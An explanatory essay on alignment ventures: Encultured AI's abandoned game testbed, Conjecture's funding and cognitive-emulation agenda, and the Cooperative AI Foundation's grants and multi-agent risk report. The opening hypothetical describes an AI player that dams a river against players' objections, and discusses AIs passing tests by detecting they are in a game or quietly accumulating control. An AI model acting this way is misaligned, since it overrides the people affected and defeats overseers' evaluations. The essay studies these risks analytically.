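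The August 2022 posts did not describe the game's rules, so the rules in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people share a valley with farms, a market and one river, and a laboratory adds an AI player told to raise the harvest. In the first week it breeds better crops, the harvest doubles, and the players are delighted. In the second week it dams the river to water the best land, and thirty players downstream lose their fields. When they complain in the chat, the AI replies politely but builds the dam higher. By the end of the month, half of the thirty have quit, and most of the remaining players want the AI gone.

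The AI did what its instructions asked but still failed. Its developers have learned, without serious harm, that it will override people's objections to reach a target. They could also use the idea of boundaries to score the failure without waiting for players to quit, by counting how often the AI changes something on another player's land without consent. A simple penalty for side effects would have counted the better crops against it too. But the score doesn't show whether the AI was too limited to connect the complaints with the dam or made the connection and carried on, and these two faults need different remedies.

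Suppose the AI asks the thirty players first, eight of them refuse, and it builds a smaller dam that leaves all eight fields alone. Everyone is happy and the AI passes the test. It may have learned to respect what belongs to other people, or it may have learned to please players who can see what it does, complain and get it removed. Both explanations fit everything that happens in the valley, but they predict different behavior from an AI that manages a real reservoir for people who can't see its decisions. Aligned AI's classifier had the same problem with lions that always stood in sand.

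Passing is therefore weaker evidence than failing, and how much weaker depends on how many dangerous systems behave well in games. Imagine 100 AI systems, 20 of which would harm people if they acted freely outside the game. If 15 of those 20 also misbehave in the valley and all the safe systems pass, 85 systems pass and five of them are dangerous. A system that passed then has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, down from 20%. If all 20 detect that they are in a game and behave well, every system passes and the chance is still 20%.

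Fun is also an imperfect measure. An AI that slowly came to own the market, the granary and the river but ran them well might leave players happier than before and so pass the test, even though many alignment researchers fear that kind of quiet accumulation of control. A harmless AI could fail because it won every contest and spoiled the game for everyone else.

### Doubts about the game and the test

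Several readers of the announcement thought that making a good game would be the hardest part. One, who had spent years on failed prototypes, pointed out that the company's website said a lot about AI but nothing about what players would do, and estimated a chance of about 80% that the founders would give up within a year. Another reader replied that Brandon Reinhart, a developer on the team, had worked on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games and then spent 12 years at Valve, where he helped lead *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The critic acknowledged that he had missed this but still could not tell what the game was about. A designer of semi-cooperative games added that experience in established genres can lead people to underestimate how much design work a new kind of game needs.

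Some of these readers suggested cheaper options. The company could put its AI into *Minecraft* or *Terraria*, which already have many players and are easy to modify, or it could build AI characters for existing studios in return for permission to run experiments. It could also make a text-based game, which would suit language models and need far less software. With any of these, the company would have learned sooner whether the test produced useful results. However, an existing game might not have had the soft bodies and detailed physical contact that the founders wanted to study, which is a reason to build a new one despite the cost.

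A reader also asked how the company could compete in the games market while optimizing for things other than what players want. The founders argued in their posts that people pay only for games they find fun, so growth would pull the company toward its purpose. A reply in the thread went further and suggested that alignment testing might be part of a game's appeal. Another reader noted that game companies have an incentive to make games as addictive as they can without provoking a backlash. Sales figures don't distinguish satisfied players from those who wish they could stop. The company would have needed to ask players what they endorsed on reflection, and under pressure to grow it might easily have stopped asking.

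The most serious doubt was whether an AI's behavior in the game would predict its behavior elsewhere. A commenter argued that it would predict almost nothing if the AI had human-level abilities, because members of the public would make no effort to hide that it was in a game, and it would realize this. Ordinary players would also be easy to manipulate, so the test itself could be dangerous. Restricting access to a few experts would reduce both problems but produce too little data, and the reason for using a game was to collect a lot of human data. Another reader proposed letting the public meet only well-vetted models while new ones play under high security. That would protect the public, but the new models would then meet only a small and unusual group of players.

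Critch and Hay claimed only that an AI that behaved badly probably shouldn't be deployed, and the argument about transfer doesn't refute that. It does undermine the more ambitious plan to set challenges for the leading laboratories, because a laboratory would want to advertise that its AI had passed.

### From games to patients

In December 2023, SCAI's *Andrew Critch* (2023), a biography for a conference in Singapore, still described Critch only as chief executive of Encultured AI. The Org dates his role at HealthcareAgents, the name under which Encultured now does business, to January 2024, 17 months after the game's announcement.

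The company presented the change on its blog as a continuation. It said it had started as a gaming-oriented research company to learn about interaction between people and AI in ways that would eventually be useful far beyond entertainment, and that healthcare now looked like the likely next step. Its long-term aim was now "artificial general healthcare", technology that could repair many kinds of complex system, from cells and organs to individuals and perhaps groups of people. It suggested that the theory needed to heal an autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, might resemble the theory needed to heal a breakdown in society. The idea of health at several scales comes from the 2022 posts. The company didn't explain in this account what had happened to the game.

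Critch gave a much darker reason in his 2024 essay. He estimated a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGIs (AI systems with general, human-level abilities) and dies out as a result. He put a further 50% on a slower process in which people survive the first AGIs and then gradually give up the economy to machines. That left a 15% chance of survival, so on his figures, people who get through the first danger have less than one chance in four of surviving the slower one.

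He calls the slower process industrial dehumanization. Mining, construction, manufacturing and freight can serve machines as well as people, while healthcare, farming, education and entertainment serve people. If the first group grows without the second, the economy could eventually run with no humans in it. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because the owners of the machines might not mind. Critch estimated from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that 1% to 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction to achieve some other goal. He therefore wanted strong industries whose customers have to be alive, because those industries would have a commercial reason to lobby for human survival.

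One reader asked Critch how human-centered industries could keep their political influence if people no longer had economic or military power. Critch agreed that people must keep some power over machines, and said that healthcare was one place where they still had it, as the final consumers. Another reader replied that machines can expand so much faster than people that any industry serving only humans would soon be tiny by comparison. This objection is strong, because an industry's lobbying power depends partly on its share of the economy, and Critch's plan needs that share to hold up. Critch described several of his reasons as bets and was content for only some of them to prove right.

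Healthcare appealed to the founders for much the same reasons in 2022 and 2024. In both years, Critch valued it because it deals with people's bodies, because health has meaning at many scales, and because rival states do not fear each other's hospitals. By 2024 he also cited the years of healthy life gained and the need for a medical AI to respect a patient's autonomy and informed consent, which he considered central to deciding what alignment means.

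Critch had changed his mind somewhat about entertainment. In the 2022 comparison, games were described as potentially stabilizing for geopolitics, but in 2024 he named entertainment and education as fields where one power might fear the other's propaganda. He still listed entertainment among the industries that serve people, though, so the theory of industrial dehumanization does not by itself explain why he left games.

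The privacy problem that had ruled out healthcare in 2022 remained. Critch said the company built its AI tools without training them on sensitive patient data, and that patients could delete their records afterward. The original plan had needed a service mainly as a source of human data for experiments. Once the company stopped asking customers for that data, privacy law was much less of an obstacle, but the customers were also no longer taking part in a testbed.

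### HealthcareAgents, theMultiplicity.ai and the money

Critch said that patients hire HealthcareAgents to gather their medical records in one place, research a health question and prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. In November 2025, HealthcareAgents was looking for a business development manager and told applicants that it was "still a small start-up". In March 2026, Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offered advocacy for patients and support for clinicians, mostly in the United States. The form lists HealthcareAgents and BayesMed as the most common of several service names that the company was trying out in advertisements, which suggests that it was still looking for its market.

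The other product, theMultiplicity.ai, sends one question to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and shows where their answers agree and disagree. According to G2's software directory page, *theMultiplicity.ai*, it can also rank options and make estimates, and a starter plan costs $5 a month. Its audience appears to be small, with about 3,000 visits a month according to Indexator's *theMultiplicity* listing, though such figures are rough. Comparing several AIs is loosely related to Critch's interest in worlds with many of them, but the product checks answers to a user's question and does not test how the models behave toward people or one another.

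It is only partly clear who funded Encultured. VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), a startup database entry, reports a total of $4.1 million. It dates the latest round to March 2023 and labels it Series A, which usually means a startup's first large round of venture capital. The entry lists no investors, no known official filing confirms the figure, and in June 2026 the entry still described Encultured as a video game company. If the date is right, that round came after FTX collapsed and before the company moved to healthcare, so investors may well have been funding the game.

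Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, is the most likely backer. Critch's 2024 essay names him as a cofounder of the healthcare company alongside Hay, but does not say whether he invested. Protocol Labs, which develops decentralized software, lists Encultured on its network's jobs board, but the listing, *Encultured AI*, does not mention an investment.

No playable version of the game seems to have reached the public. LessWrong's page for the company lists only the four posts from its launch. Two years later, a reader who noticed the change of business asked Critch for a postmortem and asked whether another team should pick up the designs and any prototypes. No postmortem is known as of October 2026. Without one, other groups can't tell whether the founders ran out of money, failed to make the game fun, or found that the test itself did not work.

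Encultured counts as having pivoted, based on evidence up to spring 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, a copy of his personal website from 30 April 2026, lists Encultured AI, HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai together as his full-time job, alongside about one day a week of research at Berkeley.

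## Could venture capital pay for alignment research?

The companies Aligned AI and Encultured AI both moved from their original research toward products they might sell. Neither raised much money, so their histories don't show what a better-funded alignment company could do. The London startup Conjecture came closest to testing that in those years. It had well-known investors and a plan to sell products, and its founders kept full control.

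The argument for a venture-funded alignment company has three premises. Investors have far more money than the donors who support alignment, so a company that appeals to them can grow faster. A company with products has to build and run AI systems, which keeps its researchers close to the systems they are trying to make safe. Revenue also frees a group from asking others for next year's budget. The corresponding objections are that investors expect growth a research group can't deliver, that product work takes people away from research, and that customers pay for software that does a job, not for safety itself.

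### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture announced itself on 8 April 2022. Two of its three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and openly released large language models. The third, Gabriel Alfour, had run a firm that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. The named investors were Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, the investor Daniel Gross, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, Arthur Breitman of Tezos, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Most were rich individuals who could back whatever interested them, so their support is only weak evidence that ordinary venture funds would pay for alignment.

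The company planned to grow quickly. Leahy hoped that within five years it could use a billion dollars to fund many small teams pursuing separate research bets. The company expected the first human-level AI to come from methods much like those of 2022, and it concentrated on aligning such systems.

Conjecture began with three lines of research. The first treated language models as simulators. A model that has learned to continue text can write both sides of a conversation between a doctor and a patient. On this view, the doctor and the patient are "simulacra", characters that the model produces, and it is a mistake to ask which of their goals the model has. The second was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a network performs internally. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its function hard to identify, so Conjecture proposed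 studying polytopes instead. These are regions of a network's internal activity within which the network behaves like a simple linear formula. The third was the history and philosophy of alignment, including ideas that researchers might have dropped too early.

According to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Polytopes had clearer meanings than neurons, but nobody could yet do anything new with them. The simulator idea was popular, but experienced researchers found it unhelpful. This assessment is fairly credible because a company that needs money has good reason to sound more positive.

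Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher at Conjecture, ran the company's incubator, Refine, which was meant to help newcomers develop research agendas radically unlike existing ones. Five people took part in the pilot and described their progress in public posts. Most said the main benefit was immersion in the field and a better understanding of its hard parts. Conjecture concluded that Refine had worked better as field-building than as research and planned no second round. Five participants are too few to show whether an incubator can produce original agendas. Refine was also an odd fit for a company, because its trainees could go on to work anywhere and the company couldn't charge for the benefit.

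### What investors need in return

Outside estimates put the money Conjecture received in 2022 at about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and its staff in mid-2023 at 22 or more. No official total is known. If a laboratory employs 20 people at an average cost of $250,000 a year, including their computing, it spends $5 million a year, and $10 million lasts two years. If the estimate is right, Conjecture raised more in one year than the Long-Term Future Fund had expected to spend on all its grants in 2021. That supports the premise about scale, although the FTX Future Fund was promising ten times as much in 2022.

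Conjecture also tried to raise money from donors, and its senior staff spent much longer than they expected talking to the established alignment funders. For a few months the company also tried too hard to make its research easy for those funders to follow, which it said slowed progress. It concluded that it should have built products and approached venture investors sooner. By Conjecture's account, the hope of grants was the first thing to distort its research, whereas critics of for-profit research usually worry about the influence of investors. The funders could reply that they were right to want research they could evaluate, and the company's own verdict on its results gives them some support.

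Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, so they depend on a few very large successes. If an investor puts $10 million into each of ten startups for a third of each, and nine fail, the tenth has to be worth $300 million for the investor just to recover the original $100 million. If the 20-person laboratory finds a product that earns exactly $5 million a year, its researchers can carry on indefinitely without asking anyone for money, but the investor will be disappointed to own a third of a small company that isn't growing.

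Leahy said at the launch that his investors cared more about progress than profitability. That probably gave the company time, but early investors can't commit later ones to the same patience, and a company that spends $5 million a year soon has to raise more.

### Product work and research

Conjecture had no product when it launched. Its founders mentioned several possible products, including access to useful models, interpretability tools and subscription software. They said they would not need to build models more powerful than anyone else's to make a profit.

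By November 2022 Conjecture had its own infrastructure for running and studying large language models, which it described as comparable to that of many large industry laboratories. The infrastructure is the best evidence for the premise that a company stays in contact with real systems, because the same engineering could serve both interpretability research and products. Conjecture considered it useful for alignment but did not count it as progress on alignment.

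The products had less to do with alignment. To protect its research from product work, Conjecture set up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, which would build many quick demonstrations and see which ones outside testers liked. In early 2023 the company released Verbalize, a speech transcription tool. A team can learn something about reliability from running a transcription service, but very little about whether a powerful AI will pursue the goals its designers intended. By one outside estimate, about a third of the staff were working on products in 2023.

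Product work displaced research at Conjecture, and so did a change of agenda. The company decided that its limited funding could support only one research agenda, and in early 2023 it chose a new one. No layoffs are documented, but several interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the company's early work on sparse autoencoders. This technique separates a network's tangled internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily, and other laboratories later used it widely. At its launch, Conjecture had said that appealing to many investors would help it give researchers the security to develop their ideas over years, but the interpretability team had that security for about one year.

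Working on real systems also gave Conjecture a reason for secrecy. In a reply under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the LessWrong copy of its launch post, the company said that serious work on current models was almost guaranteed to turn up ideas for making AI more powerful. Conjecture therefore kept its research private unless an internal review cleared it for publication, a policy that bound all its employees. It hoped that other organizations would publish similar policies, but by November 2022 none had. Secrecy made sense given the company's fears, but it kept outsiders from checking much of the research or building on it, so the field gained less from each dollar that investors supplied.

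### Cognitive emulation

In 2023, Conjecture chose cognitive emulation, or CoEm, as its agenda. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building AI systems whose abilities their developers can predict and limit. The company considered this much easier than making a very powerful AI share human values, and a useful step toward that goal.

The proposal uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works although nobody understands how. Large language models are mostly Magic, and their developers make them more capable by adding data and computing power, which adds more Magic. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where it was. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and makes programmers mark any code where that protection is off.

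The "emulation" is of human reasoning, not of the brain. Conjecture did not care whether a step ran on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as its results matched what a person would logically do and nothing unexpected happened in the background. It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Some safety thinkers favor uploads, detailed simulations of a particular person's brain. People would trust a CoEm system because they could follow how it works, whereas an upload would be a black box that they trusted because they trusted the person.

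Suppose an insurer wants software to decide claims. It could give each claim to a large language model, which answers "pay" or "refuse". Or it could divide the job as a careful clerk would. Ordinary code checks that the policy was in force, a small model reads the customer's account and picks the cause of the damage, more code looks up that cause in the policy, and a second small model checks whether the repair bill fits the damage. Only the two small models are Magic. If the first model mistakes a flood for a burst pipe, an employee can see the error and correct that step. With the single large model, the employee can only reword the request and try again.

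Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a design, CoEm, that does not rely on the most intelligent model available, autonomous agents, large black boxes, or a training process that shapes a system's whole behavior without supervision. A person stays involved throughout. The company thought that people already know how to run reasonably safe institutions made up of beings with human abilities, and that laws and workplaces assume those abilities, so a system that stays within them should fail in familiar ways. As a test, Conjecture proposed that anyone should be able to replace a person in an organization with a CoEm system without changing much about how the organization behaves.

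The company hoped that people would use these systems to speed up alignment research before anyone released an AI with general, human-level abilities. It aimed to remove the danger posed by the AI itself, and admitted that malicious or careless users could still cause disasters.

Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong mostly complained that they couldn't evaluate the proposal, because Conjecture had withheld technical details while other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Several people asked for one concrete line of research. One said the post read like a wish, because anyone who could build understandable, humanlike systems on demand would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Another pointed out that researchers had tried for decades to build AI from understandable parts, and got poor results until they switched to the opaque methods Conjecture calls Magic.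 This objection is serious because the proposal depends on succeeding where those researchers had failed.

Critics also doubted that humanlike systems would be safe. People are hard to interpret and often behave badly, and a thousand fast copies of a humanlike mind would not have ordinary human limits. One defender replied that engineers could read and edit every connection in such a system, reset its memory and run it through the same situation thousands of times, none of which they can do with a person. This answers the worry about interpretability better than the one about numbers, because a company could run so many copies so quickly that people would lose track of them, even if each copy was easy to understand.

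Another objection was that cognitive emulation helps only if the whole system works and people adopt it, whereas a small group usually helps by producing parts that others can use, as Conjecture's interpretability work did. Another reader saw this as a strength, because few groups will try an approach that either fails completely or succeeds on a large scale. Venture investors view such approaches in much the same way, so in that respect the agenda suited Conjecture's funding better than the company's earlier research had.

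### Would customers pay for safety?

The strategic questions raised about the proposal also applied to the business. One reader asked whether a CoEm system could compete with ordinary deep learning, whether users would prefer it, and, if not, whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning everything else.

The insurance example shows why competition matters. If each of the two small models is right 98% of the time and the ordinary code never fails, both models are right on about 96% of claims, so the insurer gets about 40 wrong decisions in 1,000. If the single large model is right on 97%, it makes 30. An insurer that cares only about the number of errors will buy the large model. One that has to explain its refusals to customers or a court may prefer the design with the small models despite the extra errors, because its staff can find the faulty step and fix it. Conjecture made this its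 selling point, saying customers could read how the system reached its answer and change it.

This gives a company something to sell, but customers would be paying for reliability in their own work, and much of the harm that worries alignment researchers would fall on other people. Suppose a safer product costs a customer an extra $1,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of expected harm spread evenly over a million people. The customer's share of that benefit is ten cents, so the customer has almost no reason to pay, even though nearly everyone else would be better off.

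Conjecture's founders described the problem in similar terms. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) compared AI companies to chemical firms that pollute a river while others drink from it. They also wrote that complexity hides responsibility. If an engineer wrote a line of code that made a social network show less of an ethnic minority's posts, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. When a neural network has the same effect, everyone can blame the algorithm. They argued that simple systems make it easier for honest developers to prove good faith.

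By that argument, customers have a strong reason to buy understandable software only where the law holds them or their suppliers responsible for what it does. The authors complained that technology companies had defeated SB-1047, a California bill that would have created liability for AI harms above $500 million. A company in Conjecture's position therefore needed lawmakers to create much of the demand for its product.

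### Control without new money

Founders who take investors' money can protect their purpose by keeping voting control, as Conjecture's founders did. A reply under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, apparently from Leahy, said that the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares and meant to keep it, preferably forever, even if the company went public. Leahy held the only board seat. If the board grew, he would have three votes, enough to outvote two other directors or tie with three.

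When a reader asked whether shareholders could sue a company that acted against their financial interests, the reply was about who held the votes and did not mention lawsuits. Benefit-corporation status is meant to protect directors in such a dispute, but it does not determine who the directors are, and the company's stated purpose is often broad. Encultured, a public benefit corporation, could drop its game and move into healthcare because both fit a general aim of helping people.

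Neither protection obliges anyone to invest again. The founders of the imaginary 20-person laboratory can win every vote for two years and then still need a new investor. That investor can't outvote them but can refuse to invest unless the company changes direction. Conjecture seems to have felt this kind of pressure. It had no known dispute with its shareholders, but within eight months it had concluded that alignment funding was too small for its plans and started a product team.

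Founders' voting control also doesn't protect a company's purpose from the founders themselves. It made it easier for Leahy and his colleagues to drop Conjecture's first research agenda, though this may have been good judgment, since they thought the agenda was failing. A stricter arrangement would pass the votes to an independent board at a set point, such as when the company reaches a certain value. Founders would then need to persuade the board before changing course, but such a board might also have kept Conjecture working on its first agenda.

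### What remained by 2026

By late 2024, Conjecture had begun calling its work "cognitive software". Leahy and Alfour used the term for software that carries out instructions a person could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They wanted developers to test and maintain AI programs as carefully as other important software. The idea kept much of cognitive emulation, including the objection to systems that nobody understands, but it was now mainly a method for building ordinary applications.

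The product was Tactics, a tool for building programs that use AI. The newest posts listed on Conjecture's website are from December 2024, and two of them explain how to build a small web app and a text-based game with Tactics. They don't mention paying customers.

The only evidence about Conjecture from 2026 is a personal newsletter. Its writer, gcoleman86, reports in *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All* that Leahy left in March to become the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. No known company statement confirms this. The newsletter does not say whether Conjecture closed, and the company's status in October 2026 is unclear. The move would fit the founders' view that safety needs pressure from outside the market.

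| Company | Reported money | Main results | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | $730,000 from angel investors (press report) | CoinRun experiment, tools for measuring and reducing gender bias | Pivoted by November 2025 |
| Encultured AI | $4.1 million (unconfirmed, from a startup database) | No public game, a healthcare service, a tool for comparing AI models | Pivoted, spring 2026 |
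| Conjecture | About $10 million in 2022 (unconfirmed outside estimate) | Research on simulators and interpretability, Refine, Verbalize, Tactics | Last company posts December 2024, unclear since |

The reported total is under $15 million, though the figures cover different periods and the companies may have raised more. Anthropic's first funding round alone was more than eight times as large. Investors were therefore willing to put large sums into a company that did alignment research, but Anthropic was also building the kind of system that Conjecture had promised not to build, and it went on to sell the large models that it studied. In their 2024 essay, Leahy and Alfour cited Anthropic's release of AI agents that operate a user's computer as an example of recklessness.

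## What is cooperative AI, and what has the foundation named after it paid for?

A donor promised the Cooperative AI Foundation $15 million before it legally existed, whereas Conjecture's founders had research ideas and spent months looking for funding. The foundation's job was to find researchers for a subject that barely had a name. That subject overlaps with what Andrew Critch wanted to study in Encultured's game, which was how AI systems behave when many of them, working for many people, have to deal with one another.

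*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and his seven co-authors at DeepMind. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine that should serve that person. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, between two or more people whose wishes all count. It takes what each agent wants as given, so it starts roughly from the point that successful alignment would reach.

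### Two good assistants and a bad result

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the foundation's first technical report, mentions an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose Ana and Ben both have such an assistant and want to eat out on Friday. Each assistant can book one table, or book everywhere and cancel the rest at the last minute. The payoff table uses the numbers that Dafoe and colleagues give for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this kind.

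| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant books everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books one table** | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana −0.5, Ben 1.5 |
| **Ana's assistant books everywhere** | Ana 1.5, Ben −0.5 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben's assistant books one table, Ana gets 1.5 when her assistant books everywhere and 1 when it books one table. If Ben's assistant books everywhere, Ana gets 0 when hers does too and −0.5 when it books one table. Ana does better if her assistant books everywhere, whatever Ben's does, and the same is true for Ben. Two assistants that serve their users faithfully will therefore both book everywhere, and each user will get 0 when both could have had 1. Neither assistant is misaligned, and making either one more loyal to its user would not help.

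The result changes if Ana's assistant can believably promise to book one table if and only if Ben's does. Ben's assistant then gets 1 for booking one table and 0 otherwise, so it books one. Repetition can also help. Suppose that after each Friday there is an even chance that the two will compete for tables again. If both hold back every time, each can expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. An assistant that cheats gets 1.5 once and nothing afterward if the other retaliates from then on. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice whenever the chance of another meeting is above one in three.

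### Four abilities

The Cooperative AI Foundation uses "cooperative intelligence" to mean the skills that promote cooperation between people, machines or organizations. Its staff acknowledge that defining these skills fully will take more research. Dafoe and colleagues group the relevant abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and use a small game to show why each is necessary.

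Understanding means predicting what others will do, often by knowing what they want. For example, one researcher may strongly prefer to work on problem C, while another would enjoy either C or D as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know the first's preference, she may start on D, and both lose a collaboration they wanted.

People who know each other's preferences may still need to communicate to cooperate. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and the stag is worth 1 to each of them. A hare is worth 0, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to choose either animal expects to lose 0.1 by going for the stag, so he hunts hare instead. If he can say "stag" and his partner understands him, both will go for it, because neither has a reason to lie.

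Talk can fail when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, so each can pretend not to hear what the other says. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other does better to swerve.

Institutions are rules, norms or laws that change the game. In the restaurant example, a charge of 1 for booking everywhere lowers the payoff of 1.5 to 0.5 and the payoff of 0 to −1, so booking one table is better whatever the other assistant does.

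A greater ability to reason about others does not always help cooperation. If Ana's and Ben's assistants both know which Friday will be their last, each will cheat on that day. Neither then has a reason to hold back on the Friday before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier Friday, so they cheat from the start. Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation can survive in such a game when the players reason less deeply about each other.

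According to Dafoe and colleagues, machine-learning research had focused heavily on games such as chess, go and two-player poker, in which cooperation is impossible because one side's gain is the other's loss. Only a few of the 144 distinct games that two players with two choices each can play are pure conflicts of this kind. Yet they estimated that 10% to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations on multi-agent topics went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. They also thought work on cooperation should start early, because conventions are hard to change once many systems rely on them.

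### The pledge and the first grants

In May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors took the argument to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI*. They wrote that AI assistants and recommendation systems influence billions of people but understand little about them. The University of Waterloo, where co-author Kate Larson teaches, summarized their proposal as more research on cooperative games, on norms, and on tools that promote cooperation.

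The commentary also announced the foundation. The foundation's donor was the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures. On the foundation's first web page, the center said it wanted to improve the quality of life of future generations.

Of the five people first named as trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft are still listed, while Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly are not. The newer trustees are Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind and Jesse Clifton. Clifton is a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, so the donor is still represented on the board. Four of the six people who wrote the *Nature* commentary are now trustees, and a fifth, Larson, is an advisor.

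The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, $500,000, went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the foundation's announcement, its donor would give the lab another $3 million directly. The total of $3.5 million is more than the foundation's first twelve grants combined.

FOCAL works on game theory for AI agents, which differ from human players in ways the standard theory largely ignores. For example, two AI agents may run on the same model. If Ana's and Ben's assistants are copies, each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice. The likely results are then 1 for both or 0 for both, so each should book one table. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one assistant's choice doesn't cause the other's. Hammond and colleagues list it among the research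 directions that might reduce conflict between AI agents.

### What the money bought

The larger grants the Cooperative AI Foundation had published by December 2024 went to American universities, and a later list includes a grant to Harvard.

| Recipient | Amount | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL) | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | Game theory for AI agents |
| Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered |
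| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Negotiation and cooperation in language models |
| Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are |
| Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | How cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents |
| Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–2025 | Combining the preferences of many people in one system |
| Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |

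At rough exchange rates, the twelve grants on the December 2024 list add up to about $3.1 million. Five more on the July 2025 list add just under $0.6 million, which brings the total to about a quarter of the original pledge. The foundation has spent more than this, because the total leaves out staff, events, fellowships and four grants that it had made that year but not yet published. The only yearly total it seems to have published is £657,000 in new grants for 2024 (Tilli 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*).

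Three of the foundation's seven listed advisors, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster at Oxford and Natasha Jaques at Washington, lead or share in funded projects. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but some of the people best placed to judge the program have also benefited from it.

Some of the money went into tests of how well AI agents cooperate. Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $134,175 to run a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS AI conference. Contestants built agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot, an existing set of simulated social situations. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams, with a prize pool of $10,000. The Concordia Contest in 2024 drew 878 entries from 197 participants. Such contests give researchers a way to measure cooperation, although a high score shows only that an agent cooperates in those particular situations.

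The foundation also spends money on people early in their careers. It chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants for its first cohort and, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 14 from 240 for its second. The foundation puts the increase in applications at 35%, which doesn't fit its earlier figure of 150. It holds a summer school every year, and 45 people attended the 2026 school in Toronto. NataliaFA, a staff member, advertised an eight-week online course for July and August 2026.

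There is still little evidence that this has changed the field. Tilli, who directs the grants, reported that 74% of those at the 2024 summer school felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. People often report this just after a free week with others in the field, so a better measure would be how many attendees are doing the research three years later. Tilli acknowledged that the foundation's work typically takes years to show measurable results.

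### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, and his colleagues published their report in February 2025. Its 44 authors include Jan Kulveit, who founded the Prague group, and Esben Kran, who founded Apart Research. The report covers dangers that arise only when several AI agents interact, or that become much worse when they do. Its central claim, as in the restaurant example, is that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users want different things.

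The paper sorts failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it. Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as rival sellers fixing prices.

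Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on different rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in two. Failure was almost guaranteed because the researchers taught the models to do opposite things. The experiment shows that the models did not resolve the conflict themselves, but it does not measure how often real systems with incompatible habits would meet.

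The paper's main evidence on conflict comes from an earlier benchmark, GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Taking more benefits an agent at first, but the resource collapses if they all do it. Of the fifteen models tested, all now old, even the best kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. The paper predicts that miscoordination will fade as AI systems improve, because better agents communicate better. It does not predict the same for conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may pursue a harmful goal more effectively.

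Seven risk factors can lead to any of these failures. The authors warn that the list may be incomplete and that the factors overlap.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information bluff, deceive or fail to reach a bargain |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads and grows as others pass it on |
| Selection pressures | Training or market competition favors aggressive or selfish agents |
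| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops, as in the 2010 stock market "flash crash" |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back |
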